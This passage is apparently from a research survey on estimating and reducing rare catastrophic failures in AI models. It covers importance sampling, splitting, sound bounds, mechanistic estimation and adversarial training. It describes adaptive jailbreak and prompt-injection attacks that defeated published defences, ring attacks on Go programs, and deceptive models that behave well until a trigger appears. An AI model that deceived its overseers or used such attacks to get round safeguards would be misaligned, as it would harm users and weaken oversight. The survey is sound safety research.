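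The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

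In a more realistic trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real answers and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no test prompt produced the term more than half the time, but at least one later prompt did. The forecasts correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

None of the trials extrapolated by much more than a factor of 1,000, and in all of them the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution. The forecasts therefore don't cover an attacker who chooses different prompts, and neither does the $3/n$ bound.

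### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. For the riskiest prompt in a deployment, they split the error in the score into parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual maximum}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}$$

The rank term $T$ comes from fitting a line to only a few top scores. Apart from a scale factor, its average depends only on how many scores the tester uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. Schwarzer and Niekum found that this average is positive for nearly any combination of the two that a tester would choose, including ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test. The method therefore usually predicts too much risk, which fits Anthropic's finding that only about a third of its forecasts were too low.

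The curvature term $C$ appears when the true tail bends away from a straight line. If very high scores are rarer than the line implies, the curvature adds to the over-prediction. If they are more common, it cancels some of the over-prediction.

The occupancy term $G$ can make the forecast dangerously low when a rare cluster of prompts, such as one unusual style of jailbreak, causes far more failures than the rest. Suppose the cluster makes up one prompt in 30,000. A test of 900 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none of them, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain three on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test misses the cluster, its ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them describes the wrong tail. A better fit would not help, because the test data include no prompts from the cluster.

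Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures, including toxicity and answer length, on WildChat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The shape of the tail differed greatly between measures and between test sizes, so no easy correction is apparent here either.

Their own remedy is to train the model to make its failures easier to forecast, using the forecast error as a loss. On its own, this loss often made the model worse, because a model can become more predictable by failing more on many tasks. They therefore blocked every update that would raise the risk on a task. In two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a one-token password and one with an agent crossing a grid full of hazards, the forecasts improved substantially and the model still did its main task. Both experiments included the rare cluster in the training data, so they don't show that the remedy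 works for unanticipated kinds of failure.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation needs a value of $p(x)$ for each test prompt, but this may be too small to measure by repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, so for many of them the probability of harm was small but not zero.

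Importance sampling measures such probabilities by making failures common and then correcting for the change. The prompt stays fixed and the randomness is all in the output. Testers draw outputs from a second model, called the proposal, which fails much more often. Write $p(y)$ for the original model's probability of producing output $y$ and $q(y)$ for the proposal's. The failure probability $\mu$ is a sum over all outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ leaves it unchanged:

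$$\mu=\sum_y p(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right]$$

The last expression is an average over outputs from the proposal, so testers can estimate it with $N$ samples:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

The estimator weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is $\mu$, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

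Suppose a model has two possible failures, A with probability $2\times10^{-5}$ and B with probability $8\times10^{-5}$, so $\mu=10^{-4}$. Someone who draws 500 outputs from the model has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. A proposal that produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4 gives both failures a weight of $2\times10^{-4}$. In 500 draws from the proposal, the tester will see about 250 failures, and the estimate is $250\times(2\times10^{-4})/500=10^{-4}$. Its standard error is about 4.5% of $\mu$. Direct sampling would need about five million draws for the same precision.

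The difficulty is finding a good proposal. Angell and colleagues make one by steering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output. They average the activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. This produces an unsafe version of the model, which they can bring closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by letting the original finish an answer that the unsafe version has begun. They use a subset of the requests to search for the settings expected to give the least variable estimates.

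This method required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. The estimates on harmful requests were checked against 10,000 direct samples per request. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, those samples contain only one failure on average, so the check is rough for the rarest cases.

The estimates could also differ greatly between prompts with the same meaning. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B without changing its meaning raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from $1.3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.28. Angell and colleagues therefore made 25 rewordings of almost every request and used the estimates from 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results. This method combines guided sampling of outputs with extrapolation over prompts, so it accounts for randomness in both.

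### What a proposal can miss

In the example above, suppose a different proposal produces failure A half the time but failure B only once in a million draws. The weight for A is now $4\times10^{-5}$ and the weight for B is 80. In 500 draws the tester will almost certainly see about 250 cases of A and none of B, and will estimate $\mu$ at $2\times10^{-5}$, a fifth of its true value. About one run in 2,000 will contain a B, and its estimate will be about 1,600 times too high. These rare overestimates keep the average over all runs correct, even though nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low.

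The tester cannot detect this from a typical run. The 250 weights are all equal, so the tester calculates a standard error of 4.5%, the same as with the good proposal, when the true standard error is about 36 times $\mu$.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two things a proposal must do:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

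Here $r$ is the proposal's own failure rate, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of failures departs from the original model's mix. The tester can check fairly easily whether $r$ has risen by counting failures. The mix is much harder to check, because the failures that would reveal a large $\chi^2$ are those the proposal hardly ever produces. Effective sample size, a common diagnostic that measures how evenly the weights are spread, can miss a large $\chi^2$ for the same reason. If the proposal gives some failure zero probability, even the average over infinitely many runs will be too low.

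A low estimate from importance sampling is therefore reassuring only if there is good reason to think the proposal reaches every important kind of failure. For example, a proposal steered with examples of crude insults may never produce polite, well-organised instructions for fraud. Running several different proposals can help, because if their estimates differ widely, at least one has missed something. However, they may all miss the same kind of failure.

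### Retraining the model and splitting its outputs

Two later methods from 2026 also hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the output, but they produce failures in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues retrain the model's weights to make failures common. Angell's steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to collect if the failure is extremely rare, whereas Yang and colleagues use a substitute goal that gives a useful signal even before anything has failed. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining special permissions and then deleting data, the substitute might reward any delete command. A substitute that includes some harmless cases only wastes samples, but one that leaves out real failures can hide them altogether. A penalty keeps the retrained model close to the original so that it does not settle on one easy way to fail.

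Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training it required. These events were simply the appearance of a certain token somewhere in a short output. They were chosen because their true probabilities could be calculated independently, which is almost impossible for something like a harmful output with probability $10^{-9}$. The result shows that importance sampling can work that far into the tail if the substitute goal is a very good guide to the event, but it doesn't show how to find such a guide for a complicated catastrophe.

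The second method is a form of splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps. If $E_1,E_2,\dots,E_K$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and $E_K$ is the failure, then

$$\Pr(E_K)=\Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2\mid E_1)\cdots\Pr(E_K\mid E_{K-1})$$

If a failure takes six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before, its probability is one in a million. The tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of samples by discarding the samples that don't reach the step and copying those that do.

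*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to partly written answers. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem to be heading towards a failure. The tester gives 50 of the 100 places to copies of those two and fills the other 50 from the remaining 98 answers. The copies share the two answers' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The other 50 share the remaining 0.98, so each has a weight of 0.0196. The original model continues all 100 answers, and the tester regroups them every few tokens. If five of the copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is $5\times0.0004=0.002$.

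The estimate is unbiased however badly the tester judges which answers look promising, because every token comes from the original model and the total weight in each group stays the same. Poor judgement only makes the estimate more variable. Liu and colleagues found that the toxicity of the text written so far was a poor guide early on, when there was little text to score. Grouping answers by the model's internal activations at first, and by toxicity later, worked better.

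The gains were modest. On one children's story prompt, where a toxic continuation had a probability of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the spread between its runs was still larger than the probability itself. Using toxicity scores alone did worse than direct sampling. Yang's gain was much larger, a factor of 800, but Yang's events were at least a hundred times rarer, and direct sampling is much less efficient for rarer events.

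Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, so that more stories counted as failures. Two methods designed around the old definition, one of them Angell's, then gave estimates about 60% too low, while estimates from splitting runs that had used internal activations were within about 2%. But a splitting run can still miss a failure that develops from ordinary-looking text. In the example, only 50 of the 100 places go to ordinary answers, so a rare failure among them will usually be absent, and when one does appear it will add a large weight of 0.0196.

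A third approach edits finished answers instead of building them up. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut a finished story, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual stories. They then use weights to correct for this preference. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known probabilities, it produced no examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, because local edits seldom reach a failure isolated from everything else the model writes.

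Splitting can also work on prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding to fix the output for each prompt, then search for prompts that cause longer and longer answers, which raise computing costs. The method requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate the prompts from random numbers as artificial token strings. They warn that the resulting probabilities allow comparisons between models but don't estimate how often users will see the failure.

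### Confidence intervals and sound lower bounds

Guided sampling gives an estimate with no guarantee that it is close to the truth. Clopper-Pearson intervals give a guarantee, at the price of going back to direct sampling. They work for random prompts, random outputs or both, provided that the draws are independent and come from the distribution of interest. Suppose $x$ of $n$ draws are failures, and let $X$ be the number that another set of $n$ draws would contain. For 95% confidence, the lower end $\underline p$ and upper end $\overline p$ of the interval solve

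$$\Pr\big[X\ge x\mid \underline p\,\big]=0.025,\qquad \Pr\big[X\le x\mid \overline p\,\big]=0.025$$

Seeing $x$ or more failures would be unlikely if the true failure probability were below the interval's lower end, as would seeing $x$ or fewer if it were above the upper end. At least 95% of intervals made this way contain the true value, whatever it is.

Ten failures in 10,000 answers give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. One failure gives an interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, with an upper end about 220 times the lower. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about $3.7/n$. This upper end is slightly above $3/n$ because the interval allows for errors in both directions.

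A lower bound of zero on the probability of harmful output is not very informative for a language model, which can usually produce almost any text with some tiny probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to raise this bound. It treats all possible outputs for a fixed prompt as a tree, where each branch adds one token and has the probability the model gives that token. An output's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Every continuation of a harmful partial output also counts as harmful, so the search can stop following that path and add the partial output's whole probability to a running total, which is the lower bound.

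The total includes only harmful outputs and counts none of them twice, so it is with certainty a lower bound on the true probability of harm. To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues favour partial outputs that are fairly probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the bound is looser but still valid.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and direct sampling and a tree search were each allowed to generate about 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling found no failure and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the probability of failure. The tree search proved that this probability was at least $4.25\times10^{-7}$, leaving a range of five orders of magnitude. With Phi-4 and a similar question, the lower bound was only $2.3\times10^{-14}$ and the upper limit was 26%.

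A lower bound on harm can prove that a model is unsafe for some purpose but can't certify that it is safe, because a very small bound may mean either that harm is very rare or that the search stopped early or covered the wrong outputs. Certifying safety requires an upper bound. The same tree could in principle supply one, because the probability of harm is at most 1 minus the total probability of the complete outputs that the tester has found harmless. But any single long answer is very improbable. If a model gives each of 128 successive tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 700,000, so checking answers one by one would hardly lower the upper bound.

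### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling and splitting both need to find failures, and some failures may be practically impossible to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability that a random input would do so is easy to estimate. If the output behaves like 256 coin flips, the probability is about $2^{-256}$.

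The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate failure rates in neural networks mechanistically, using the way a model computes its output to work out how often a failure should occur, without needing an example. In a paper from the center, Wu and Hilton call the general task low probability estimation. They studied it with greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random. In place of a real failure, they used an arbitrary event, the model outputting one particular token. They tested three small language models on eight kinds of random prompt, and picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. To find the correct probabilities, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of prompt.

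Their main mechanistic method runs the model on $n$ random prompts and records the activations used to calculate the final token scores. It splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours the chosen token and the other containing everything else. If the two parts vary independently, any first part could occur with any second part, so $n$ records supply $n^2$ combinations. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Both will be unusual together with a probability of $10^{-8}$, so the token will almost certainly be absent from 65,536 prompts, but about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations will produce it.

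This method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling over prompts, which involved searching for prompts that raise the chosen token's score. Wu and Hilton still think mechanistic estimation is worth pursuing. Using importance sampling to make failures rarer amounts to adversarial training, which trains a model on the failures that a search has found. A mechanistic estimate could serve as a training target even when the search finds no failures.

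The method's weak point is its assumption that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that the parts are uncorrelated by construction but can still depend on each other, especially at extreme values. In their experiments, this dependence mostly led to overestimates of the probabilities of rare events. They replaced the recombination step with splitting in activation space, which moves samples in stages towards the region where the model chooses the token. This avoids the independence assumption but relies on a fitted model of the activation distribution, which may also be wrong in the tail.

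The better method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$, which gives a penalty of 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low but only 1.4 if it is ten times too high. Recombination can do better under penalties this uneven because it tends to overestimate. When the penalties were roughly equal, the splitting method of Parulekar and Liu did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

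The center's research has since moved to wide networks with random weights, where the mathematics is easier. In 2026 it reported mechanistic estimates with relative errors sometimes below 30% for events 100 times rarer than $1/N$. A set of $N$ random samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing such an event. This is a large improvement on sampling, but it applies only to untrained networks. It is reasonable to treat many of a random network's weights as unrelated, but training coordinates them. If a model has learned to misbehave whenever it sees a certain signal, its weights contain structure that an assumption of independence leaves out.

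### The need for a catastrophe detector

All these methods rely on the function $h$ to recognise a failure. For the failures that matter most, $h$ has to be a catastrophe detector, and its own errors limit how small a probability anyone can measure. Suppose catastrophes have a true probability $\mu$, and the detector catches a fraction $s$ of them but also flags a fraction $f$ of harmless outputs. Even a perfect estimation method would then give

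$$\Pr[\text{flagged}]=s\mu+f(1-\mu)$$

If the true catastrophe rate $\mu$ is one in a billion and the detector's false-positive rate $f$ is one in a million, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every real catastrophe, and the estimate is about 1,000 times too high. Guided sampling does not correct this error by itself, because it steers towards whatever the detector flags. In one of Nazeri's experiments, the detector flagged an answer about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi as harmful because it named a common networking package, although the answer had just told the user that hacking was illegal.

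False alarms matter even more for the use that Wu and Hilton have in mind. They want to be able to catch a model that behaves well in training and badly once it recognises that it is in the real world. No test can include every clue that might give this away, so they suggest an artificial distribution of inputs that is wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet. Let $W$ be the wide distribution, and suppose it gives every input at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability that the input has in real use. Then

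$$\Pr_{\text{real use}}[\text{catastrophe}]\le\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Pr_{W}[\text{catastrophe}]$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, limiting the real risk to one in a million requires the probability of catastrophe under $W$ to be below $10^{-12}$. Most inputs from such a wide distribution would be strange, and a model might do something that looks catastrophic only because it is confused. Wu and Hilton therefore say that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

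A strict definition of catastrophe makes real catastrophes easier to miss. Estimates, like clean tests, also miss any kind of failure that the detector never recognises. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause such harm without their language model judge detecting it.

Many catastrophes would also not be visible in a single output. Wu and Hilton's experiments concern one token, whereas the behaviour they worry about involves long sequences of actions and responses from the outside world. To judge a plan or code, a detector would have to predict what happens when the plan is carried out or the code is run.

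## Searching for failures and training them away

Adversarial training aims to reduce how often a model fails, not just measure it, by searching for failures and training the model on those it finds.

### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to minimise the adversarial risk defined earlier. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\delta$ for the alteration. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, state the objective for image classifiers as

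$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation changes the parameters to lower the loss on what that search finds.

A round begins with a small batch of training images. For each image, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the program puts it back at the limit:

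$$\delta_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y\big)\Big)$$

After perhaps 20 such steps, the program keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower the average loss on them. It then moves on to the next batch and searches again, because the model has changed. With 20 search steps, a round takes about 21 times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

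If the search found the worst alteration every time, lowering the loss there would lower the maximum too. But the search climbs from one starting point and can stop at a local peak. Whatever alteration $\hat\delta$ it finds,

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),y\big)\le\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which puts no limit on the true maximum. Suppose an image has two harmful alterations, with losses of 3 and 5, and the search always finds the one with a loss of 3. Training may reduce that loss to 0.1, and the developer will then see a worst loss of 0.1 while the other alteration still has a loss of 5. Training can also flatten the loss around the training images, which leaves the search with no slope to follow but doesn't remove the failures. Certified training avoids the problem by minimising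 an upper bound.

Even an accurate average failure rate can hide groups of inputs that fail far more often. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the images in a standard training set, choosing images near the boundary between two classes, and then trained a classifier adversarially. An ordinary attack changed the classifier's label for 36.8% of the images it had classified correctly. With the same limit on pixel changes, an attack restored the original label for 91.1% of the mislabelled images whose wrong labels the classifier had learned. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a memorised wrong label ought to be easy to dislodge, but the 36.8% figure alone would not have revealed it.

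The inner search is harder with text. Words are discrete, so gradient-based search works poorly, and often no program can reliably tell whether a text counts as a failure. People may then have to both find the failures and judge them.

### Redwood Research's injury experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 with a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Christiano proposed the project, which resembles his "learning with catastrophes" and used paid reviewers as the oracle. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write the next one. The system was supposed to never introduce a new physical injury to any character.

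The researchers trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to filter the story-writing model's sentences, rather than retrain that model. Whenever the classifier rejected a sentence, the system generated another. If the classifier let through a sentence describing an injury, that counted as a catastrophic failure.

The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 human-labelled snippets of fan fiction. Contractors then attacked it by writing injurious snippets, and could submit any that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of being injurious. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data, and GPT-3 paraphrases of the contractors' work added another 12,514. Finally, the contractors produced 4,904 more using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round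 of attack.

For the final tests, the classifiers were set to reject any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This threw out around a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the system could generate another, and human raters liked the sentences that passed the filter about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Classifier | Injuries missed in random snippets | Time to find a failure, with the tool | Time to find a failure, without it |
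|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 2 of 2,447 | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the failure rate on random stories. Much of the low rate is due to the strict threshold, which both classifiers had. Two misses in 2,447 give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could easily have failed to detect even a tenfold improvement.

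After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find failures, but they kept finding them. Someone reading random snippets would have had to read about 50,000 to find one that the final classifier missed, while a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes. The earlier classifiers also missed most of the failures found in the final one, so the training had probably not created them.

The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). The team had hoped for many nines of reliability, such as 99.999%. Ziegler also explained why they had measured both random failures and resistance to attack. A deceptive model might misbehave only after an obvious sign that training is over, and an attacker's strange inputs are a rough test for that. Or it might misbehave at random,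 so rarely that it probably wouldn't do so during testing but would at some point in a long deployment.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research later wrote that it had fallen well short of its target and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher had produced a sentence, padded with irrelevant phrases, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

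They attributed much of this to their own choices. They had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, which produced borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on the worst failures. They updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors repeated a trick that worked. They also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of learning more about injuries. If so, some of the doubling in attack time would not carry over to a different style of attack.

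Redwood Research concluded that high reliability would be hard to achieve, but did not think the experiment had shown it to be impossible. For future work, the team wanted tasks in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. A classifier that overlooks an injury because it misunderstands the story has failed benignly, in Christiano's sense. A bigger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little about malign failures from that improvement.

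### Superhuman Go programs

If misunderstanding causes failures, more capable models should have fewer of them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that safety researchers had often expected greater capability alone to make models robust. Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs play far better than any human.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The opponent mentioned earlier, which beat KataGo in 97% of games, had trained against a frozen copy of it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this opponent was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the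 whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72% of games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end home computers. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the opponent's games. Without a computer's help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

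The ring attack resulted from a failed defence. Wang and colleagues first trained an opponent that tricked a version of KataGo that played without search into ending the game too early. They added a rule against this, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new opponent against the protected version, and it learned the ring attack.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original opponent soon won none of 50 games against an updated KataGo using 32 visits. But after more training against updated versions of KataGo, the opponent won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

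Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two new defences as well as later versions of this one. In one of the new defences, the attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the vulnerability. They then trained attackers against each defence.

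| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | New form of ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
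| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defender had beaten all the earlier attackers from its own training. The separately trained attacker was trained without access to the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, yet it won most games at 512 visits. Its 4% win rate at 4,096 visits suggests the defence made attacks harder. But the rings differed only in ways human players found subtle, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them. The program had learned to handle the rings it encountered in training, but not rings in general.

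KataGo can be superhuman on average and still have this weakness because it learned from games between strong, similar players, who rarely build these rings. Training therefore barely penalizes misjudging them. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that training only by self-play is the cause, though they did not test this directly.

Go programs should have been unusually easy to defend. An attacker can make only legal moves, and defending against attacks need not weaken ordinary play, since the aim in both is to win. The results don't rule out a robust Go program. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks impractical to find. The bottleneck is the search for attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

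### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The Go defences looked strong until someone trained a new attacker. The reason is the order in which things happen. Let $A$ be a fixed collection of attacks and $S$ everything the threat model allows. For any model,

$$\max_{x\in A}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\le\max_{x\in S}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

A developer who adjusts a defence until the attacks in $A$ stop working lowers the left side but may leave the right side unchanged. Testing the finished defence on $A$, or on similar attacks, then overstates its robustness. An adaptive attack starts from the finished defence and searches $S$ again.

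In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and used the results of each attempt to improve the next.

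| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |

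Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The figure for MELON assumes an attacker who knows how it works. Without that knowledge, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. The researchers measured the twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, differently because the attacker also had to make the model do another task well. The attack got past it every time, and the model did the substituted task with over 80% accuracy. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

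People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the tests, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues think the trained defences failed because their training used attacks prepared in advance. In image classifiers, only training that searches for new attacks against the current model, as in the min-max objective, has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in the search. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

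Defences for web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, show a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups that led to harmful actions, such as entering a password on an attacker's page. An automated attacker could try up to ten versions of each page and learn from the defence's responses. The researchers tested 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups.

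Adaptation explains only part of that average. With no defence, the original pages already succeeded 92% of the time against screenshot-only agents and 89% against the others, and most defences barely lowered those rates. Adaptation had the largest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots. It raised the success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% when SnapGuard protected agents that also received the list. These agents ran on an open model with eight billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

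Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages, which cut the attack success rate from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The rates before retraining match those for the original pages, so the drop to zero seems to be another result against fixed attacks.

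### Failures that testers cannot trigger

Christiano argued in 2018 that developers will probably miss some failures however hard they test. Suppose that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The 16th then takes about 18 hours and the 25th more than a year. Doubling the testing time uncovers only about one more failure. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a deployed model will meet situations that testers had no time to try. If it meets a thousand times as many situations as they tried, about ten more failures will appear.

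Some failures may be impossible for any realistic search to find. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an example from Christiano that involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well until the primes appear in its input. The model could easily recognise them, since checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to produce them. If somebody eventually publishes the primes, the deployed model may well encounter them.

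Christiano's remedy was to make the tester's job easier, an approach called relaxed adversarial training. Instead of producing an input that causes a failure, the opponent only describes one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then examines the model and estimates what it would do. If $\alpha$ is such a description, Hubinger's version penalises the model by roughly

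$$\max_\alpha\ \Pr[\text{deployment input fits }\alpha]\times\Pr[\text{model behaves unacceptably}\mid\alpha]$$

Suppose the overseer thinks the factors have a 1% chance of turning up in deployment, and that the model would misbehave 90% of the time if they did. The penalty is then 0.9%, and the overseer can calculate it without knowing the factors. The Alignment Research Center has tried to estimate failure rates without examples of failure, and such estimates could provide a similar penalty.

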